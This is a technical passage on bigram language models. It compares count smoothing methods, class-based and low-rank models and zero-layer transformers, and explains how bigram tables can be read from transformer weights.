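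Absolute discounting subtracts a fixed amount D, between 0 and 1, from every non-zero count. It then distributes what it has removed in proportion to the overall token frequencies P(y):

P(y|x) = max(c(x,y) − D, 0) / c(x) + [D N₊(x) / c(x)] P(y)

N₊(x) is the number of different successors of x in the corpus. The method subtracts D from the count of each successor, so the factor in square brackets is exactly the probability removed, and the row still sums to one.

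Kneser–Ney smoothing keeps the discount but replaces P(y) with

N₋(y) / Σ_z N₋(z)

where N₋(y) is the number of different tokens that come before y in the corpus. Goodman's example is "Francisco", which is a fairly common word but nearly always follows "San". Absolute discounting would give it a substantial probability after "on", whereas Kneser–Ney gives it very little because it has so few different predecessors. Goodman reports that versions of Kneser–Ney outperformed all the other smoothing methods in a detailed comparison. The best was a modified version with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more.

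### The missing blue bike

Suppose that a small corpus has three current tokens and three possible next tokens, with these invented counts:

| Current token | car | bike | bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| blue | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fresh | 0 | 0 | 6 |

"Blue bike" and "blue bread" are both missing. A human reader would expect the bike to be more likely, because "blue" resembles "red". The next table shows what each method predicts after "blue", with D = 0.5 wherever there is a discount:

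| Method | car | bike | bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Absolute discounting | 0.8438 | 0.0625 | 0.0938 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Token frequencies only | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Two classes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Discounted counts, remainder from the two classes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

None of the three smoothing methods gives "bike" more probability than "bread". Absolute discounting gives more probability to "bread", which is the more common word. The three methods use only the row for "blue" and overall statistics for each next token, so they don't use the similarity between "blue" and "red".

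The two-class model is a narrow factored model in which each row is a mixture of two distributions. In the best fit, one distribution is for vehicles and the other is for bread. The rows for "red" and "blue" both consist entirely of the vehicle distribution, which is the average of their observed successors, six cars and four bikes. "Blue bike" therefore gets a probability of 0.4.

Whether 0.4 is an improvement depends on how often "bike" follows "blue" in the language. If it does so with probability q, and "car" follows otherwise, the two-class model has a lower loss on that row than Kneser–Ney when q is above 17%. If the word were "wine" instead of "bike", the counts could be exactly the same, since "red wine" is common and "blue wine" is not, but 0.4 would be too high. Brown and colleagues noticed the same problem with "Thursday" and "Friday", which occur in very similar contexts, although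 people rarely say "Thank God it's Thursday".

More text helps the counted model tell these cases apart. If every count in the example were 100 times larger, Kneser–Ney would lower "blue bike" from 0.0625 to 0.0006, because 200 occurrences of "blue", all followed by "car", are strong evidence against "blue bike". The two-class model would still predict 0.4. Sharing therefore helps most in rows with little data and hurts once a row has enough data of its own.

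The last method in the table gets some of both benefits by keeping the discounted counts and using the two classes only to distribute the remaining 0.25. It assigns higher probabilities to "car" and "bike" than Kneser–Ney does, and a lower one to "bread". A practical version would also mix in the token frequencies so that "blue bread" did not have zero probability.

### Low-rank counts between unigram and bigram

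In *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles*, Parikh, Dyer and colleagues (2013) treat the step from bigrams to unigrams as a reduction in rank. When a bigram count is zero, ordinary smoothing falls back on a unigram model, which does not use the current token to predict the next one. They wanted a model between the two, which they call a "1.5-gram".

They measure the difference between the count table A and an approximation B with the generalised KL divergence

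gKL(A||B) = Σ_x Σ_y (A[x,y] log(A[x,y] / B[x,y]) − A[x,y] + B[x,y])

The best approximation of any given rank under this measure has the same row sums and column sums as the original table. This settles the case of rank one. In a rank-one table every row is a multiple of the same list, and the only such table with the right sums has the entries

B[x,y] = c(x) c′(y) / n

where c′(y) is the number of bigrams that end in y, and n is the total number of bigrams. Dividing by the row sum c(x) leaves c′(y)/n for every x, which is the unigram model. At full rank the approximation equals the raw bigram counts. Ranks between 1 and V therefore give models between unigram and bigram.

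Because the row sums match, the gKL divergence divided by n is the average KL divergence between the rows of the corpus table and those of the approximation, weighted by P(x). This average is the excess cross-entropy, which training a zero-layer transformer also minimises, but over a different set of tables.

### Why low rank in the logits is different

A low-rank count table adds distributions together, as in the two-class model. A softmax with low-rank logits multiplies factors, one for each coordinate, and then normalises. Each model can represent some tables at a small width that would require a large width in the other.

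No row of probabilities in the colour example is a combination of the other two, so the table has rank three and two classes cannot fit it. But a zero-layer transformer with a width of one can get as close as desired. For example, the unembeddings of "car", "bike" and "bread" could be 1, 0.99 and −1, and the embeddings of "red", "blue" and "fresh" could be 10, 1,000 and −10. After "red", the model gives "car" a probability of 0.525 and "bike" 0.475. After "blue", it gives "bike" only 0.00005. The unembeddings of "car" and "bike" differ by only 0.01, but the embedding of "blue" multiplies that difference by 1,000.

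So a narrow width does not guarantee that a zero-layer transformer will fill in the missing pair, because the result also depends on how long it is trained. In this example, gradient descent first learns a direction in which the unembeddings of the three next tokens are in the proportions 0.43, 0.38 and −0.82. At that stage "bike" is nearly as likely as "car" after "blue". Longer training can separate the two words and drive the probability of "blue bike" towards zero. Stopping early therefore smooths the predictions here, whereas in the two-class model the restriction on rank is enough to do this.

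In other cases the count table is simpler. Suppose every row is a mixture of two distributions A and B, and the ratio P(y|A)/P(y|B) is different for every token y. The probabilities then have rank two. But the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms, so if the rows mix A and B in enough different proportions, a softmax model needs a width of V − 1 to fit them exactly. The earlier row with probabilities split between "king" and "woman" is a milder example. An additive model can mix a class that contains "king" with one that contains "woman", and if neither class contains "queen" or "man", those words get zero probability.

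### Class-based bigram models

Brown and colleagues assigned each word to exactly one class. If g(x) is the class of x, their bigram model is

P(y|x) = P(g(y)|g(x)) P(y|g(y))

Words in the same class have identical rows in the probability table, and the members of a class follow every word in the same proportions to one another. With C classes and a vocabulary of V words, the table has rank at most C, and the model has C² − 1 + V − C free parameters. For 1,000 classes and the vocabulary of 260,741, that is about 1.26 million.

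The classes came from bigram counts alone. The method starts with many small classes and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger loses the least mutual information between adjacent classes. It produced groups such as the days of the week, the months, and a class of "that" with two misspellings of it. By the Good–Turing estimate, 0.02% of class pairs in new text would be unseen, compared with 2.2% of word pairs. But grouping words made the predictions less precise. In trigram tests on a separate corpus, the class model had a perplexity of 271, compared with 244 for the word model. Interpolating the two gave 236.

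Saul and Pereira (1997), in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, let each word belong to several classes with different probabilities:

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|c) P(c|x)

This generalizes the two-class model above to C classes. Its 2CV parameters form two narrow matrices with the same shapes as W_U and W_E in a zero-layer transformer of width C, but their entries are probabilities and the model has no softmax. It is equivalent to Parikh and colleagues' low-rank approximation of unaltered bigram counts when both factors of that approximation are non-negative.

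These are true bigram results, from business news with a vocabulary of 60,000, 78 million words for training and 13 million for testing. The right half of the table is for a counted bigram model that used the class model for smoothing:

| Classes | Class model, training perplexity | Class model, test perplexity | Smoothed counts, test perplexity | Smoothed counts, unseen pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
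| 1 | 964.7 | 964.9 | 167.1 | 293,175 |
| 2 | 771.2 | 772.2 | 166.2 | 259,360 |
| 8 | 399.5 | 401.5 | 164.1 | 190,178 |
| 32 | 278.9 | 283.2 | 161.7 | 150,958 |

With one class, the model is the unigram model. Raw bigram counts had a training perplexity of 123.6 but gave zero probability to 4.5% of the test words. With 32 classes, the model achieved about 60% of the reduction in training loss, in nats, that bigram counts achieved over unigrams. It hardly overfitted, as its training and test losses differed by only 0.015 nats, and it gave every word pair in the test text a positive probability.

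Even so, the 32-class model was far worse than smoothed counts. Its perplexity on new text was 283.2, compared with 167.1 for counts smoothed with unigrams, a difference of 0.53 nats in loss. Common pairs contribute most to the loss, and counting estimates them well without grouping words into classes. The classes helped with rarer pairs. Smoothing the counts with 32 classes instead of unigrams nearly halved the perplexity on unseen pairs, which accounts for about nine tenths of the overall improvement from 167.1 to 161.7.

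A zero-layer transformer of width 768 is much more flexible than a mixture of 32 classes, so it should fall less far behind counting on the common pairs. These results suggest where its advantage over counting could come from, but not whether it would predict better overall.

### Adding low-rank tables to the counts

Parikh and colleagues also keep the original counts. Their method, power low rank ensembles (PLRE), starts with discounted counts, fills in the remaining probability from low-rank tables, and ends with the Kneser–Ney distribution. PLRE resembles the sparse plus low-rank models described earlier, but it adds probabilities instead of logits.

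The "power" in the name refers to the power, between 0 and 1, to which they raise each count before factorising. This reduces the dominance of common pairs. At a power of zero, every non-zero count becomes 1, so the sum for each next token is its number of different predecessors, N₋(y). The best rank-one approximation of that table gives the lower-order distribution of Kneser–Ney, just as that of the original counts gives ordinary unigrams. In their experiments, they set the power for the intermediate tables to 0.5.

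They compared test perplexities on English and Russian text, using trigram models for the small corpora and 4-gram models for the large ones:

| Corpus | 1,024 classes | Kneser–Ney | Modified Kneser–Ney | PLRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small English | 119.70 | 104.56 | 100.07 | 95.15 |
| Small Russian | 284.09 | 262.02 | 260.19 | 238.96 |
| Large English | – | – | 77.90 | 75.66 |
| Large Russian | – | – | 289.63 | 264.59 |

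The gain over modified Kneser–Ney is about 0.05 nats on the small English corpus and 0.09 on the small Russian one. The Russian corpus has a quarter as many words and a vocabulary more than four times as large, at 77,000, which makes far more of its word pairs rare. With bigrams alone, the gain is small for English, but for Russian it is about as large as with trigrams. This fits the blue bike example, in which sharing helps most where counts are low.

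The ranks were very low. For the small English corpus, they tried 18 and 90 dimensions, which are 0.1% and 0.5% of the vocabulary size. But the low-rank tables only had to fill in what the counts left over. A zero-layer transformer also has to represent the common pairs with its coordinates, so it needs more of them.

### The log-bilinear model

The closest early relative of a zero-layer transformer is the log-bilinear model that Mnih and Hinton (2007) introduced in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*. It gives each word y a vector r_y, predicts a vector for the next word by a linear calculation, and scores every candidate by a dot product followed by a softmax. With one word of context, its logits would be

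L[x,y] = r_y · (M r_x) + b_y

where M is a learned square matrix. This is a zero-layer transformer with an output bias, in which u_y = r_y and e_x = M r_x. The matrix M removes the symmetry that makes plain weight tying so harmful, although the embeddings still have to be a linear function of the unembeddings.

Mnih and Hinton used 100 coordinates for a vocabulary of 17,964 words of news text. Their shortest context was two words, so they did not test the bigram case. After training on 10 million words, the models had these perplexities on new text:

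| Words of context | Log-bilinear | Modified Kneser–Ney | Log-bilinear averaged with the best counted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132.9 | 124.3 | 102.2 |
| 5 | 124.7 | 116.2 | 96.5 |

The counted model does better at both lengths. In a second experiment, with 14 million words and a lower final learning rate, the log-bilinear model reached a perplexity of 117.0 with five words of context and 107.8 with ten. The best Kneser–Ney model reached 123.2, and longer contexts did not improve it. Parikh and colleagues later obtained 108.4 on the same text with only three words of context.

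A narrow softmax model thus overtook plain counting when it could use more context, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast that most never recur. A zero-layer transformer cannot use more context, and common tokens occur often enough for their counts to be accurate. Averaging the two kinds of model still improved predictions, evidently because each corrected some of the other's errors. But part of that gain came from context, since the counted model used five words even when the log-bilinear model used two.

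### Artificial languages with and without shared structure

On real text it is hard to tell whether a model wins because similar tokens really do behave alike. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, controlled this by generating the languages themselves. In one type, they drew the next-symbol probabilities for each context independently, so that one context was no guide to another. In another type, the probabilities came from a softmax of an output matrix times a vector built from the symbols in the context, so similar contexts had similar successors. They trained transformers and smoothed count models on 50,000 strings, each about 40 symbols long on average, and estimated the KL divergence from the true distribution over whole strings:

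| Language | Symbols | Best counted model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contexts, bigram | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Independent contexts, 6-gram | 16 | 50.35 | 86.38 |
| Shared structure, 6-gram | 16 | 3.11 | 3.68 |
| Shared structure, 8-gram | 64 | 25.72 | 9.52 |
| Shared structure, 12-gram | 256 | 89.90 | 33.99 |

The transformers and the counting model tied on the bigram languages. With 16 symbols there are only 256 possible pairs, and two million symbols of training text give thousands of observations for an average pair, so neither method needed to share information between pairs. The experiment also doesn't test low-rank approximation, because the transformers' output layer had a width of 128, well above the vocabulary size.

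The longer contexts show what would happen with scarcer data. When contexts are independent, similarity between them is misleading and counting does much better. When contexts share structure, the transformers do better, but only once there are so many contexts that counts become unreliable. A bigram table for a large vocabulary contains both situations, since its common rows have plenty of data, while its rare rows have little and probably resemble other rows.

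A simpler neural model did better than the transformers in the last two languages, where it had divergences of 5.96 and 11.20. It concatenates vectors for a fixed number of preceding symbols and passes them through a small network. It therefore has the right context length built in, as a zero-layer transformer does for bigrams.

### Storage, training, queries and updates

The counted table has V² possible entries but needs to store only the pairs that occur. At two bytes for the next token's ID and four for the count, the 130 million bigrams that Barkeshli and colleagues found take up about 780 megabytes. Dropping pairs that occur five times or fewer reduces this to about 200 megabytes. A zero-layer transformer of width 768 with GPT-2's vocabulary needs about 310 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, or half that at two. The two models are similar in size here, but only the counted table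 grows with the corpus.

| | Smoothed counts | Low-rank counts | Zero-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | One entry per observed pair | 2 × rank × V | 2 × width × V |
| Training | One addition per position | Counting, then a factorisation | Many gradient steps over all V logits |
| Probability of one pair | A lookup | One multiplication per unit of rank | One per unit of width, after normalisation |
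| Adding text | Add the new counts | Factorise again | Train further |

The two models differ most in how much computation they take to train. For each position, a zero-layer transformer of this size needs about 116 million multiplications to compute the logits and the gradients for both matrices, while counting needs one addition. The transformer has only 50,257 different inputs, so grouping the positions by current token reduces one gradient step on the entire corpus to the computation for 50,257 single positions, however long the text is. But this grouping requires the bigram counts, and collecting them already produces the counted model.

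Parikh and colleagues needed about four minutes on eight processors to train PLRE on the small English corpus with trigrams, and 3.2 hours on 837 million words with 4-grams. They also stress that querying their model takes little computation. A softmax model must normally compute all V logits to find the probability of one token, whereas a low-rank count table already has the correct row sums. But a zero-layer transformer has only V different rows, so one can compute log Z_x once for each token and store it. Looking up a pair then takes 768 multiplications.

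Counts are also easier to change. Adding or removing a document changes only the counts of the pairs it contains. A zero-layer transformer uses the same vectors for many pairs, so changing the vectors to fit one pair also affects its predictions for others.

*The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) uses this flexibility in full transformers. Its method stores the most frequent next tokens after sequences of up to five tokens, in tables of up to 797 gigabytes kept in ordinary computer memory. It then adds a sum of those next tokens' unembeddings, weighted by their observed frequencies, to each token's embedding. For a single token of context, this sum is approximately Σ_y P(y|x) u_y, the average unembedding that the best zero-layer predictions have to match. Standard transformers would have needed 46–89% more computation to reach the same loss.

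They then mixed in tables counted from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, without further training. Giving the new table a weight of one quarter lowered the average loss on tasks from each field, although accuracy improved less consistently. The experiments compare transformers with and without counts, so they do not measure how a counted bigram table compares with a learned one. But they show that a learned model with many layers can still benefit from a table of counts, and that the table can be replaced without any gradient steps.

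## How can the table be read from the weights, and what carries over to deeper models?

A zero-layer transformer stores its logit table as two factors. Multiplying them gives every entry, and the table can then be compared with the corpus row by row. Deeper transformers contain the same product, but it accounts for only part of their bigram predictions.

### From weights to probabilities

At GPT-2's size the full table would take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per logit. It is easier to work through it in blocks of, say, 1,000 current tokens, which need about 200 megabytes each:

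1. Multiply the 1,000 embeddings by all the unembeddings, and add the output bias if there is one. (For a model with layer normalisation, use the normalised embeddings.)
2. Subtract each row's mean from its logits.
3. Apply the softmax to each row to get Q(y|x).
4. Compute the KL divergence of each row from the corpus counts, Σ_y P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)], where the sum runs over the observed successors of x.

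The second step is a row shift, so it doesn't change the predictions, but it removes an arbitrary difference between tables from separate training runs. Subtracting the average unembedding from every u_y can also do this for the whole table at once. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that unembeddings with a mean of zero give logits with a mean of zero.

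Centred logits are still a poor match for the logarithms of the counts. A row's mean includes every token in the vocabulary, and most of them never follow x. Longer training pushes the logits of those tokens down, which lowers the mean and raises the centred logits of the tokens that do follow x, even if the predictions barely change. Making the comparison after the softmax is therefore safer.

The KL divergences, weighted by P(x), add up to the training loss minus H, which provides a check on the code. Weighting by P(x) also keeps rare tokens from dominating the list of worst rows. In the invented four-token model, the row for "a" has a divergence of 0.518 and the row for "cat" has 0.258, but "cat" is twice as common, so each adds 0.086 to the loss. If a token occurs once and the model gives its only observed successor a probability of 10%, the divergence is 2.3 nats, though 10% may be a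 sensible prediction for new text.

### Singular directions without the full table

An SVD shows which patterns the table consists of. Computing one for a 50,257 by 50,257 table would be very slow, but the factors are narrow enough to avoid this. The technical appendix of Elhage and colleagues recommends keeping such matrices as products, split at the narrowest point. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), a page of source code from an open-source interpretability library, contains the full calculation. It starts with an SVD of each factor:

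W_U = A S Bᵀ and W_E = C T Dᵀ

A and D have V rows and d columns, and the other four matrices are d by d. The product is then

W_U W_E = A (S Bᵀ C T) Dᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only d by d. If its SVD is X Σ Yᵀ, the table equals (A X) Σ (D Y)ᵀ. The columns of A X are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of D Y, so this is the SVD of the whole table. Σ holds the singular values, A X the patterns over next tokens, and D Y the patterns over current tokens. The work grows as V d² instead of V³, which is roughly 4,300 times fewer operations at GPT-2's size, ignoring constant factors.

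In the four-token model, both factors have singular values of 2 and √2, and their patterns line up, so the middle matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, the singular values found earlier. Usually the patterns do not line up, and multiplying the factors' singular values does not give the singular values of their product.

Another shortcut is to use the reversed product W_E W_U, which is only d by d. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the table and the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is the sum of the logits for each token following itself. But its singular values are different. In the example they are 4 and 0 instead of 4 and 2, so the sum of their squares is 16 instead of 20. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in their software and had to correct a diagram of how attention heads combine. The correct sum of squares is the trace of (W_Uᵀ W_U)(W_E W_Eᵀ), which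 also needs only d by d matrices.

A large singular value does not guarantee that a pattern matters for prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on the centred unembedding matrices of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Changing a model's final vector along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did. Yet on average it changed the predictions several times as much. Dropping the smallest directions also raised the loss more than dropping the same number of random ones, in all ten models. Xu explains this by writing the variance of the logit errors as a sum over pairs of tokens:

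Var(δ) = Σ_{y<z} Q(y|x) Q(z|x) (δ[x,y] − δ[x,z])²

Only pairs of likely tokens have much weight, whereas a singular value counts every token equally. The directions with small singular values accounted for much of the difference between the leading candidates for the next token.

Xu suggests that training may produce this arrangement, because the part of the logits that separates observed from unobserved successors keeps growing while the log-ratios between observed successors stay finite. The experiments support this idea only for the small directions. In a zero-layer transformer, the table also depends on W_E, and nobody seems to have repeated the test there. A reasonable precaution is to subtract the P(y)-weighted average unembedding and multiply each e_x by √P(x) and each u_y by √P(y) before taking the SVD. This is the solvable approximation to the training loss described earlier, and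 it keeps the two factors narrow.

### Why single coordinates mean nothing

The table stays the same if we replace W_E with M W_E and W_U with W_U M⁻¹, where M is any invertible d by d matrix. So if coordinate 12 is large for every verb in one model, another model with the same table may have no such coordinate.

Similarities between embeddings can change just as drastically. In the four-token model, "the" and "a" have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Dividing the second coordinate of every embedding by 10 and multiplying that of every unembedding by 10 leaves the table unchanged, but it raises this similarity to 0.98 and lowers the similarity between the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" from 0 to −0.98. The reverse rescaling makes the articles look like opposites and the nouns nearly identical.

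Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity which changes while the model's function stays the same is a property of the parameterisation, and not of the model. In a zero-layer transformer, this rule sorts common measurements as follows:

| Same for every M | Depends on M |
|---|---|
| Logits and probabilities | The value of a single coordinate |
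| Rank and singular values of the table | Singular values of W_E or W_U alone |
| Exact parallelograms and other linear dependences | Lengths, distances and angles within W_E or W_U |
| Whether an unembedding lies inside the region that others enclose | Nearest neighbours by distance or cosine |

For measuring how similar two tokens are, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, suggest comparing rows of the product instead of the learned vectors. The dot product of the rows for x and z is

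e_xᵀ (W_Uᵀ W_U) e_z

so one needs only a single extra d by d matrix. For "the" and "a" it gives 2, and a cosine of 1/3, whatever M is. With centred unembeddings, row shifts do not affect it either.

Training does pick one pair of factors, and the regularisation influences which. Steck and colleagues studied this in linear models for recommending products. When they penalised the size of the product of the two matrices, the scale of each coordinate was arbitrary. When they penalised each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the factors were determined up to rotations and reflections, which don't change cosines. They leave open whether the resulting cosines measure similarity well. TransformerLens can convert any factored table to a balanced form of this kind by giving each factor the square roots of the table's singular values. If the singular values are all different, the coordinates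 are unique up to their signs.

*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) removes the freedom another way, by fixing the vectors of d tokens in advance, which works as long as those vectors are linearly independent.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if two softmax models of the same width make identical predictions, their vectors differ only by some M, apart from a constant vector that can be added to every unembedding. The theorem requires that one model's embeddings span all d dimensions, and that the differences between its unembeddings do too. But models with nearly the same loss can have very different vectors, because large changes to the logits of unlikely tokens barely affect the KL divergence. If every probability exceeds some minimum, the KL divergence does bound the average squared distance between the logits, but for GPT-2's vocabulary this bound is at least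 24 million times the divergence. Two training runs may therefore agree on all the common pairs while their vectors have no simple relation.

### The unembedding is not an inverse

If the unembedding exactly undid the embedding, their product would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict the current token again. This would also require a width of V, because the identity matrix has rank V.

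In larger models with separate matrices, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are nearly orthogonal on average. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. This cosine depends on the basis, because a change of basis M multiplies embeddings by M and unembeddings by its inverse transpose, but the dot product u_x · e_x stays the same. This dot product is the logit for x after x, and it should be low for most tokens because immediate repetition is rare in ordinary text.

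### The direct path

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector that it receives. The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added, and multiplying it by W_U turns this sum into a sum of logits. Attention consists of several heads, each of which moves information between positions. For a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, Elhage and colleagues write the logits for the token after t_n as

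W_U W_E t_n + Σ_h Σ_j A_h[n,j] W_U W_h W_E t_j

where A_h[n,j] is the attention that head h gives from position n to position j, and W_h is the matrix that the head applies. The first term is the direct path. It contains no earlier token, so it can affect only bigram statistics.

It is not the log bigram table, though, because other terms depend on the current token as well. A head that attends to its own position adds A_h[n,n] W_U W_h W_E t_n, which is another bigram contribution. Suppose for simplicity that the direct path had its own table, independent of the other components. The slope of the loss for one of its entries would be

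P(x) · (average of Q(y|context) over contexts ending in x − P(y|x))

Training would adjust the entry until the whole model's average prediction matched the bigram frequency. If other components raised the logit of "Obama" by 5 after every "Barack", the best entry in the direct path would be 5 lower. This is why Elhage and colleagues call the direct path a kind of "residual". They report that it often seems to help with bigrams that more general grammatical rules do not cover, such as this one.

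### Why "Barack Obama" is cheap

Grammar may predict that a surname follows "Barack", but not that the surname is "Obama". A narrow table can still store this exception easily, because a single successor dominates the row. The embedding of "Barack" only has to point towards the unembedding of "Obama" and be long enough. With random unembeddings of length one and a width of 768, an embedding of length 20 gives "Obama" a probability of about 0.9999 out of GPT-2's whole vocabulary. No unembedding has to move, so predictions after other tokens do not get worse. The same width can store a different dominant successor for each of thousands of other names.

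The other logits in the row also need little accuracy. By Xu's formula, an error matters only for pairs in which both tokens are likely, and a row with one near-certain successor has no such pairs. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99, independent errors in all the logits raise the loss by about a fiftieth as much as errors of the same size would in a row with many equally likely successors. "Strong tea" is harder to store, even though both words are more common, because "strong" has many other successors whose probabilities the correction would change.

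In a deeper transformer, the embedding of "Barack" is also the input to every layer, so training cannot fit it to the direct path alone. Elhage and colleagues also found that, in wide models, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, and that some dimensions served only one of the two. A dimension that only the embeddings use contributes nothing to W_U W_E. The direct path of such a model may therefore have an effective rank well below d.

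### How much of the bigram table is in the direct path?

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, locate bigram prediction mainly in the first feed-forward layer. They also measured what remains when a model keeps only its embeddings, unembeddings and layer normalisation. The table shows how strongly each version's token-level losses correlated with those of a bigram model:

| Model | Whole model | Direct path only | Direct path with a fitted linear map |
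|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

The direct path probably captures less about particular token pairs than even these modest correlations suggest, because a model that had learned only token frequencies would also correlate with the bigram losses.

The fitted map is a d by d matrix between the embeddings and unembeddings. It changes the table, as the matrix M in the log-bilinear model does, because no inverse cancels it as one would in a change of basis. The large improvement suggests that the embeddings distinguish the current tokens well enough for bigram prediction, but that their directions do not match the unembeddings until the layers have transformed them. Chang and Bergen warn that a fitted map can also create predictions that the model never makes at that stage.

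Weight tying makes the direct path even harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Gemma use weight tying, so their direct paths have the symmetry described earlier, apart from the effects of normalisation. Each token's logit for following itself is the squared length of its embedding, which is never negative, and the layers have to counteract this in ordinary text.

The final layer normalisation also divides the whole vector by a number that depends on the context. The rest of the operation can be folded into the weights, but this division still makes the direct path count for more in some contexts than in others. So a better way to measure a deep model's bigram predictions is to run the model on real text and average its probabilities over all contexts that end in the same token. This average includes every layer's contribution, and the same KL divergence can be used to compare it with the corpus counts.
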